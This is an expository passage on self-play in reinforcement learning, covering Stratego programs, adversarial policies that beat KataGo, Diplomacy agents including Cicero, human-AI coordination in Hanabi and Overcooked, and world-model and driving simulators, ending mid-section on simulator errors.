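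DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego from scratch by self-play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates the number of possible continuations at around 10⁵³⁵, or 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as in Go, and describes the program as reaching the level of a human expert. According to DeepMind (2022), DeepNash chose each move directly from its network's output, without tree search. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash ranked third on Gravon, a website for online Stratego, and won nearly every match against earlier programs.

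That ranking overstated its strength. In *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) point out that most players had left Gravon by then, and that only 25 appear in its final ranking for 2022. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who played against it won.

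### How Ataraxos beat the best human player

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego better than any person. It also learned only from self-play. One network arranges the pieces, another chooses moves, and both learn from the results of the same games.

The main difficulty in training was the tendency to cycle through strategies, which is worse in games with hidden information. Ataraxos damps its learning with a penalty for moving too far from random play and a limit on how much the networks change at each step, rather than using a league of opponents. Both start high, to allow fast early progress without instability, and then come down together. The program never reached its full strength if the penalty fell too slowly, and if it fell too fast, the program became predictable, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

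The team then trained a third network, the belief network, to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. Its training examples came from Ataraxos's own games, where the identity of every piece is known. Given what one player has seen so far, the network predicts the hidden pieces one at a time, based partly on its earlier predictions. For example, if it has already placed the opponent's only Marshal, it won't place another. Repeating the process produces a collection of complete boards in which likely arrangements appear more often.

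Ataraxos uses these boards to search before each move:

1. Sample many complete boards that fit what it has seen.
2. Try each candidate move on every sampled board, and let the move network play both sides for a limited number of turns.
3. Use the network to estimate the value of each position reached, and average these estimates to get a value q(a) for each candidate move a.
4. Adjust the move network's probabilities in favour of the moves with higher values, then choose a move at random using the new probabilities.

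The fourth step resembles one more step of training, applied only to the current decision. The new probabilities π are the ones that maximise

Σ π(a)·q(a) − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, π₀)

KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term favours moves with high values. The second penalises moving away from random play, ρ, and the third penalises moving away from the move network's original probabilities, π₀. The constants α and η set the strength of the penalties. The solution is

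π(a) ∝ [π₀(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · exp(η·q(a))]^(1/(1 + αη))

Suppose Ataraxos must choose between attacking an unknown piece and waiting. In 70 of 100 sampled boards the piece is weak, and attacking leads to positions worth an average of 0.4. In the other 30 it is a Bomb, which destroys the attacker, and the average is −0.6. Attacking is then worth 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10. Suppose also that waiting is worth −0.10, the move network gave attacking a probability of 20%, and random play would choose each option half the time. With α = 0.05 and η = 5, the formula raises the probability of attacking to about 42%. A chess program would pick the better move, but Ataraxos still waits some of the time, which makes it harder for an opponent to work out what its pieces are.

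This method assumes that the opponent arranges and moves pieces much as Ataraxos would, but people play differently. To help the belief network cope with unfamiliar cases, the team used the standard technique of randomly switching off parts of it during training. The assumption evidently did not weaken Ataraxos much. Over three weeks, it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time to study it between games, and earned an extra $100 for each win.

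| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Search before each move | No | Yes |
| Demonstration games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The estimate of DeepNash's cost relies partly on a DeepNash developer's memory of how long training took. The two programs have never played each other, because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works.

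Results in Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the game, give a rough idea of how much the search adds. Without search, Ataraxos beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with three draws. With search, it won a second series by 31 wins to 14, with five draws, even though Niemeijer had already played 50 games against a program with the same opening arrangements. The same approach also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, although the program's partners were copies of itself, not people.

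Ataraxos shows that an AI can learn a game with a very large amount of hidden information without training on human games. Better methods also cut self-play to about a thirtieth of the amount DeepNash used. Sokota and colleagues still limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Their simulator ran about ten million moves a second, and the rules of Stratego specified exactly what to program.

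### How a weak player beats KataGo

The programs discussed so far got their results against people and other programs that were trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained an opponent, called an adversary, only to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learns from self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any person.

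The adversary also used AlphaZero's method, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

The adversary started from random play, so at first it would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it against an early, weaker version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. Later they also let KataGo search further ahead. The adversary learned even from games it lost, because its network had to predict details such as which player would own each point on the board at the end.

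The first successful adversary beat KataGo by getting it to end the game too soon. A Go game ends when both players pass, and KataGo was playing under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board exactly as it stands. The adversary left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo passed without removing them, so the territory did not count, and the adversary then passed and won. Human players would normally agree that the stones were dead and give KataGo the game, so the adversary seems to have exploited the scoring rules more than a weakness at Go itself.

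Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and trained a second adversary, which exposed a real mistake in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost the game because it lost so many stones.

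| Adversary's method | Version of KataGo | Simulations per move by KataGo | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early passing | Original | No search | 99.9% |
| Capturing a ring | With the passing fix | No search | 100% of 1,048 |
| Capturing a ring | With the passing fix | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| Capturing a ring | Original | 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 simulations a move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The fix hardly changed its general strength, and the fixed version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used search. Training the early-passing adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and no adversary took more than 14%.

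The adversaries are bad at Go and lose easily to amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo. They win by exploiting particular mistakes, and people can learn to do the same. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the ring strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer. KataGo is not the only vulnerable program. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack on a copy of AlphaZero, which won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when it used 800 simulations a move.

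### Attempts to repair the flaw

Once developers knew about the ring strategy, the obvious remedy was to train on it. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and trained a new adversary against each.

KataGo's developers had already added hand-made positions containing rings to its training. This protected it from the original adversary, but a new one won 91% of games. Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, the last adversary still won 81% of games. They also trained a Go program with a different type of network, in case the flaw came from the way KataGo's network processes the board. An adversary beat that program in 78% of games. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on capturing a ring.

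The alternating defence is similar to AlphaStar's training, in which exploiters can find weaknesses that the main agents are then trained to fix. But the results in Go show that fixing each known version of a weakness may leave the underlying mistake in place. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning a general rule for when a ring is in danger.

### Why self-play misses such mistakes

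Self-play trains a program on the positions that its own games reach. If d(s) is the share of training positions that are of type s, the error that training reduces is roughly

average error = Σ d(s) · error(s)

A large mistake adds almost nothing to this average if d(s) is tiny. Suppose a dangerous ring appeared in one self-play game in ten million. A program that trained on 4.9 million games, as AlphaGo Zero did in its first run, would have about a 61% chance of never seeing one. Even if it saw one or two, they would probably have a negligible effect on the network. But an adversary can steer every game towards positions where the error is largest.

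More self-play does not necessarily help. Two copies of KataGo share the same weakness, so neither sets the trap and neither loses by falling into it. Easy tricks tend to disappear during training because one copy finds them by chance and the other learns to respond. The ring strategy takes many moves that KataGo rates as bad, so its copies rarely try them. Searching further ahead helps somewhat, but the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and the network may not detect the danger until the capture is close.

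In a zero-sum game, only perfect play is safe against every opponent. Idealised forms of self-play converge on perfect play, but KataGo has not reached it. Game theorists measure this shortfall as exploitability, which is the average score of the best possible opponent against the program minus the score under perfect play. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and the players take turns to go first, perfect play by both sides averages 0. The second adversary won 95.7% of its games, for an average score of 0.957 − 0.043 = 0.914, so KataGo's exploitability in that setting was at least 0.914 out of a possible 1. By this measure KataGo was close to the worst possible player, even though it could beat every human professional.

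### Average strength and rare failures

One reply is that exploitability is the wrong measure for most purposes. Nearly all of KataGo's opponents try to play good Go, and at that it remains far better than any person. A July 2026 match supports this. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presented the result as a first for humanity. Shin also had five hours for his moves, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each one and could not calculate during his turns.

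Shin lost the first game despite the handicap, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that he won by avoiding fights and protecting his early lead. Observers had expected him to do worse, because KataGo had easily beaten other professionals who had the same handicap. The match is good evidence that KataGo's ordinary play is still well above human level.

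The reply holds when a failure does little harm and nobody is trying to cause one. A Go student who reviews games with KataGo loses very little if it misjudges a ring once in several million positions. For a program that protects a bank's network, the average failure rate matters much less, because attackers will look for a situation it handles badly and exploit it repeatedly. A failure rate of one in a million with ordinary users can become 95% against someone who knows how to cause the failure.

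Rare failures can also be unacceptable when there is no attacker, as when a self-driving car meets an unusual situation on the road. Ordinary testing finds such failures slowly. Even AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins are weak evidence of reliability, since a program that lost 5% of its games would still win 60 in a row about once in 22 tries. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million, with 95% confidence, takes about three million trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble the situations the system will meet in use.

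Training an adversary is a much faster way to find mistakes, but it requires a simulator to practise in and a clear score to measure success. Wang and colleagues had both, as did those who tried to repair the flaw. Despite these advantages, and although the program was already far better than any person, none of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested withstood a new adversary.

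## Diplomacy: self-play when success depends on other people

Stratego hides half the pieces but still has only two players. The board game Diplomacy has seven, and none of them can win without help from others. A computer can still calculate the result of every turn exactly, and the rules still determine the score. Diplomacy is therefore a good test of how much self-play depends on the last of AlphaZero's five conditions, that the game is two-player and zero-sum.

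### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, and it can include random choices, such as bluffing one time in five. Let u(σ, τ) be the first player's average score when she follows strategy σ and her opponent follows τ. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's average score is −u(σ, τ). John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value v, and that the first player has a strategy σ* for which

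u(σ*, τ) ≥ v for every τ

The second player has a strategy τ* that holds the first player to v or less. Together, σ* and τ* form an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a balanced game v is 0, so someone who plays an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time breaks even against both a champion and someone who always plays rock.

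In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) credit this guarantee for the success of self-play without human data in chess, Go and poker. With enough computing power, suitable self-play methods converge on an equilibrium, and it doesn't matter which one. If one training run produces σ₁ for the first player and a separate run produces τ₂ for the second, the first player still gets exactly v, because σ₁ guarantees her at least that much and τ₂ prevents her from getting more. Real programs only approximate an equilibrium, which is why KataGo can lose to an adversary.

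An opponent's mistakes do no harm either, but a partner's can. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two tiny games. In the competitive game, a program would get 3 points against the best reply, and gets 7 when its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it would get 8 points with its human partner's help, but gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

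### Two perfect players who score nothing together

Suppose two players each choose A or B without talking. Both score 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. In self-play, a program plays this game with a copy of itself, starting with slight random preferences. If the two copies happen to choose A a little more often, choosing A scores slightly better on average, and training strengthens the preference until both always choose A. Another run can settle on B in the same way. Each program gets a perfect score with its own copy, but if a program from the first run plays with one from the second, both score 0 in every game.

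More training can't help, because neither program is making a mistake that would show up in its own games. A player who chooses A with probability p scores p with a partner who always chooses A and 1 − p with one who always chooses B, so no strategy can guarantee more than ½. To do better, the player needs to know what the partner will do. The rules treat A and B exactly alike, so the player can't compute this from the rules, but it might learn it from a single record of the partner's habits.

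The guarantee also fails when three or more players compete for a fixed prize. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each name one of the others. If two of them name each other, they split the prize, and otherwise all three share it equally. Ann and Bob naming each other is an equilibrium, and so is Bob and Cat naming each other. If Ann trained in a self-play run that settled on the first alliance, and Bob and Cat trained in a run that settled on the second, Ann gets nothing.

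Self-play can still succeed without the guarantee. Bakhtin and colleagues note that it has worked in six-player poker, where players have little to gain from helping each other.

### Learning Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy's seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, each trying to capture 18 of its 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that players therefore have to form alliances. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves. If nobody wins outright, a player with C centres scores C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. The seven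 scores add up to 1, so the average score is about 14.3%.

Earlier programs had learned from people, including the one that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained on more than 150,000 human games in *No Press Diplomacy*. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, then built DORA, which learned entirely from self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so DORA finds new sets by making small changes to those it already rates highly. Instead of using AlphaZero's tree search, it looks one turn ahead and calculates an approximate equilibrium among the most promising orders.

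DORA played 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It scored 87% on average, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. The programs included SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games. Another, the "human-started" program, used DORA's basic method but began with networks trained on human games, and it kept using one of those networks to suggest moves throughout self-play.

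| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score (average player: 14.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |

The two DORA runs used the same method, yet each did badly when outnumbered by the other, which rules out mediocre play as the explanation for DORA's 11% among SearchBots. The runs had evidently learned incompatible conventions. When two units attack together, for example, either can lead while the other supports it, but the attack fails if both players expect to lead.

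### Keeping self-play close to human play

The remedy came from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their method, piKL, starts with a model τ that has learned to imitate people, and looks for move probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π, τ)

Here Q(a) is the expected score from move a. The KL term is a penalty like those in Ataraxos's search, but for moving away from human play. The solution is

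π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose that in some position people support their ally 80% of the time and attack him 20%, and that supporting is worth 0.30 and attacking 0.40. With λ = 1, the formula raises the probability of attacking only to 22%. With λ = 0.1 it becomes 40%, and with λ = 0.01 almost 100%. Lowering λ therefore shifts play from human-like moves toward those that score best. Since each player's best move depends on what the others do, piKL recalculates everyone's probabilities many times.

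In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues used this method throughout self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. The program models the other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, so it draws their λ from a range of values. For its own moves it uses a λ near the bottom of the range, which lets it play better than the people it is likely to face.

The team tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six human players and one program, and nobody knew which player it was. BRBot had learned the best reply to the imitation model without allowing for stronger human play.

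| Program | Average score | Rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are three or four percentage points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, or even than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much more convincing, at nearly three standard errors. Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to work with, although they disagreed about which version. One wrote that DORA had "a habit of annoying many players and doing badly as a result".

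AlphaStar's penalty for straying from human play mainly helped it find good strategies, which it might also have found with more practice. In Diplomacy, an agent can also learn from human games which of many workable conventions the other players use. It can't learn that from any amount of practice against copies of itself.

### Negotiating in English

In the full game, players negotiate privately in pairs before each turn, and they don't have to keep their promises. Self-play is even less useful here, because there is no reason a language developed between copies of a program would be English. Meta's program Cicero, presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), therefore relied heavily on human data. The team had records of 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included conversations, with 12.9 million messages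 in all. They used the messages to further train a language model that had already learned from internet text.

A model that only imitates these messages would negotiate about as well as the people who wrote them. Cicero plans its moves first and then writes messages to support the plan:

1. Predict every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, using a model that imitates people.
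2. Adjust the predictions with piKL, which makes a move more likely if it benefits the player who makes it.
3. Choose a good move for Cicero, and a move for the recipient that she might plausibly agree to and that helps Cicero.
4. Write a message that fits both moves, and discard drafts that make no sense, contradict the plan or give too much away.

Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message. The second step gives it some protection against lies. If Austria promises to withdraw but would gain a lot by attacking, piKL raises the predicted chance of an attack. Self-play trained the network that estimates how good each position is, and piKL kept the play in those games close to human play. The games did not include conversations because they would have taken too much computing power.

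The planning improved the messages. Experts rated 21% of the messages from the language model alone as high quality, and 37% when the model was also given the position and the plan. Cicero then played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were playing a program. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

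Cicero reached a strong human level in a fast form of the game, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It sometimes contradicted its plans, and longer negotiations might have exposed this more often. It also modelled how a message would affect the current turn, but not how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

### Working with strangers in Hanabi and Overcooked

Private conventions cause just as much trouble in fully cooperative games as in Diplomacy, where players also compete. In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to tell each other what to play. A team can score up to 25 points, and three mistakes end the game. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 programs separately with the same self-play method. The programs averaged 23.97 points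 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, a program hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Overcooked is a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points for delivering soup. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play programs learned rigid routines. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the routine required both cooks to walk in one particular direction, so the programs kept bumping into human partners who walked in the other. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a model to imitate the players in half of them. They then trained a program to cooperate with that model. In a study with 60 people, this program did better than the self-play programs in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in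 the other two.

Learning a group's habits can give a program an advantage over expert human players. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi programs trained with human data did better with unfamiliar partners than people who had played for more than 500 hours. The comparison somewhat favoured the programs, because the experts had mostly played with people they knew, and the training games may have been closer to the test partners' style than to the experts' own.

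### Conventions in business and politics

Business and politics often involve situations like the choice between A and B. A supplier who opens with a very high price may be inviting a counteroffer or politely refusing to sell, depending on the trade and the country. A party leader has to judge which concessions supporters will see as a compromise and which as a betrayal. Contract law and electoral rules don't contain the answers, because these are facts about what people expect of each other. An AI system could negotiate with copies of itself a million times and become excellent at a kind of bargaining that nobody else practises. This problem would remain even if a program could calculate the consequences of every possible deal.

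Human data of this kind does not have to be plentiful. If Cicero's 12.9 million messages averaged 20 tokens each, they would come to about 260 million tokens, or roughly a millionth of the estimated stock of public text. Relevance matters more than volume, and relevant records may be hard to get because most negotiations are private. Conventions also change, so old records go out of date and developers would still need some new human data. Running out of public text would not necessarily stop them from getting it. If AI systems come to deal mostly with each other, they will need to know each other's conventions more than human ones.

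### Training for unfamiliar partners

Some researchers think that better self-play can remove much of the need for human data. Hu and colleagues suggest avoiding arbitrary choices, and give the example of ten levers, nine worth 1 point and one worth 0.9. Two players score only if they pull the same lever. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only a ninth of the time. The sensible choice is the odd one out, which earns 0.9 every time. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours differently for each player during training so that no colour could acquire a secret meaning. With 20 human partners, their program averaged 15.75 points, against 9.15 for a program trained by ordinary self-play.

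Another approach is to practise with many different partners. Strouse trained an Overcooked program with a group of self-play programs and earlier, less skilled versions of them (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021). With human partners, it scored higher than a program trained by ordinary self-play and one trained with a model of human players. This suggests that much of the benefit Carroll and colleagues got from their human model may have come from exposure to less predictable partners, a possibility they had raised.

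But the variety has to include what real partners want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to cook only tomato soup. A program trained by Strouse's method spoiled the soup by adding onions, because its practice partners had all learned to maximise the score and onion soup was the best way to do that.

Practice in many different kitchens also helps. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reported that programs trained by self-play in this way could cooperate with people, which challenged the view that self-play isn't enough. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that varied surroundings alone do not prevent private conventions. In a simple foraging game with new partners and new locations, a program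 that had practised only with copies of itself scored about half as much as one that had also practised with varied partners. In an Overcooked study with 73 people, the method that varied both partners and surroundings had the highest average score of six programs.

These results are good evidence that a program can learn without human data to cooperate with people when there are few sensible ways to do a task. For example, cooks can walk round a kitchen in only two directions, and a program can practise both. The approach is much less promising for negotiation, because self-play is unlikely to produce a partner that speaks English.

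### Learning on contact

A program could also learn a partner's conventions during play. In the game with A and B, if the partner always makes the same choice, a player who copies the partner's last choice loses at most one round and scores at least 99 out of 100. If both players copy each other, they can swap choices forever, so one of them has to hesitate or choose at random. Carroll and colleagues proposed giving a program several models of human players and letting it choose the one that best fits its current partner. Zhang and colleagues trained their program to predict what would happen next, and found that it formed an internal estimate of its partner's skill. This kind of learning still takes information from people, but not from existing text. It is also risky when early mistakes have serious consequences, as in Hanabi or in a negotiation that happens only once.

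Language models might need less of this learning because their training text already describes many human conventions. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 at Hanabi without training it on the game. Its partners were programs that the team had trained on more than 100,000 human games to play like people.

| Method in the two-player game | Human Hanabi data | Average score |
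|---|---|---|
| Trained with an imitation model | The full collection, 101,096 games | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning, a kind of self-play designed to prevent private codes | None | 21.04 |
| Trained with an imitation model | 1,858 games | 19.41 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A written description of the conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 |

The best method without human data beat the one that used a small set of human games and came close to the one that used the full set. That top score is somewhat inflated because the test partners had learned from the same games. DeepSeek-R1 nearly doubled its score when its instructions described the conventions, but at least half of its games still ended with no points. In three-player games, the description made almost no difference (14.62 against 14.38), although both scores were higher than any other method's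 within the challenge's data limits. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 test games, and current models are much more capable, so these results are weak evidence of how well language models can now work with strangers.

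## Driving: self-play in an approximate simulator

Every game discussed so far has precise rules, so programmers could write exact simulators. Nobody can do this for a city street, where the result of turning the wheel depends on the tyres, the weather and what other people do next. Researchers can instead train a network to predict what will happen, or write a simplified simulator by hand and accept some errors.

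### The part of the simulator that MuZero replaced

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, is known for mastering Go, chess and shogi without the rules. This is true only of its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, list three ways in which AlphaZero used the rules while looking ahead: to compute the position after each move, to find the legal moves there, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero replaced all three with a learned model, which consists of three functions:

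s₀ = h(board)  (r, s′) = g(s, a)  (p, v) = f(s)

The function h turns the current board into a list of numbers, s₀. Given such a list and a possible move a, g predicts any points scored, r, and the list for the next position, s′. The function f estimates move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. To look four moves ahead, MuZero applies g four times without consulting a board. It learned by comparing its predictions, up to five moves ahead, with what happened in games it had played. The lists don't have to describe the board, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect play.

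MuZero still used the exact rules outside the search to determine the legal moves in the current position, carry out the move it chose and score the finished game. At 800 simulations a move, it needed one exact calculation for each move it played, where AlphaZero needed hundreds. That saving would be very valuable if each step took place in the real world. But MuZero still needed somewhere to practise, and it learned from games played under the real rules.

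In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, and its play kept improving when its search time was raised from the 0.1 seconds used in training to ten seconds. It also set a new record on 57 Atari video games, but searching more than about 100 simulations a move didn't improve its Atari play, perhaps because its model was less accurate there. Even the version of MuZero designed to need less experience used 200 million frames of each Atari game, about 39 days of continuous play.

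### World models that learn from recordings

A program can practise inside a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Dreamer 3 learns this way, and it was tested on a long-standing challenge for AI, finding a diamond in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, build and make tools. Finding one takes a long chain of steps, and experienced players need about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported that Dreamer 3 found diamonds without any human data, but it needed up to 100 million steps in the real game, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. A robot or a car could not safely make a beginner's mistakes for that long.

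Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained their system, Dreamer 4, on recordings of people playing instead of having it practise in the real game. The recordings covered 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors and included video, key presses, mouse movements and a log of events such as making a tool. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict when an event would earn a reward. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, with a penalty for departing too far from the players' behaviour. Unlike MuZero, it had to learn the outcome signal as well as the effects of its actions.

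Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test games. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of them, compared with 11% for a program that imitated the same players and started from a large pretrained model. Practice inside the world model therefore improved on imitation, but remained far below human level. The world model was more impressive. A person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with five in the best earlier model. However, its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

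Most of the recordings didn't need to include the players' actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours of the video, the model's predictions improved 85% as much as with the full set on one measure, and just as much on another. Video without such records is far more plentiful, so this could greatly increase the supply of training data. Video of people at work or play would still be human data, though, and a model can't reliably predict the results of actions that nobody in the videos has tried.

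### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program through self-play in a hand-written simulator called Gigaflow, without any recordings of human drivers. The simulator represents road users as boxes on a map and gives the program their positions, sizes and speeds directly, so the program doesn't have to interpret camera images.

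Gigaflow runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics chips, with up to 150 road users in each world. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The team estimates that training costs less than $5 per million kilometres, which works out to no more than about $8,000 for the full run.

One network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each agent has its own destination and tries to maximise a reward with nine hand-written terms. Three terms reward reaching waypoints, keeping to the lane and moving forward. The other six penalise collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration or braking, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and time spent moving. Like the rewards for OpenAI Five, these terms use human knowledge but no human data.

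The weights on most of the reward terms vary at random from one driver to the next. For example, reaching a waypoint earns 1 point, and a collision at v metres per second subtracts w + 0.1v points, where w is between 0 and 3. At 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, a cautious driver with w = 3 loses 4 points in a collision, and a reckless one with w = 0 loses only 1. Drivers can't see each other's weights or destinations, so they have to cope with both cautious and reckless drivers. The team also had up to 10% of drivers brake suddenly for no reason and up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles.

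The network soon had little left to learn from ordinary driving, so the team discarded about 80% of the experience and kept the moments when an action turned out noticeably better or worse than the network had predicted. This made training 2.3 times as fast. Some skills still took a very long time to learn. When an obstacle closed all but one lane of a road, the cars merged reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of training.

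The finished program beat the best earlier programs on three sets of tests, all of them simulated. The scores are out of 100.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier program in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

These results are good evidence that self-play can produce competent driving in simulators other than the one used for training, but weaker evidence about driving among people. Gigaflow's training used altered versions of CARLA's maps. nuPlan and Waymax take their scenes from recordings of real traffic, but in these tests a simple formula for keeping a safe distance controlled the other cars. Each scene lasted only 8 to 14 seconds.

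In a longer test, the program averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. But every other road user was a copy of the program with the same cautious settings. Like a Hanabi program's score with its usual partner, the figure mostly reflects how well the program works with familiar partners, rather than how safely it would drive among strangers.

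Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also measured how closely the program's driving resembled that of people. It scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving and about 0.66 for the best imitation program. A program that never moved scored 0.50, so 0.62 is less impressive than it first appears. The team did not test the program on real roads and wrote that they could not make claims about the physical world until there were methods for transferring the program to it.

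### How training exploits a simulator's errors

A simulator can be accurate on average and still be a poor place to train. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let e(π) be the error in the simulator's score for it:

simulated score(π) = real score(π) + e(π)

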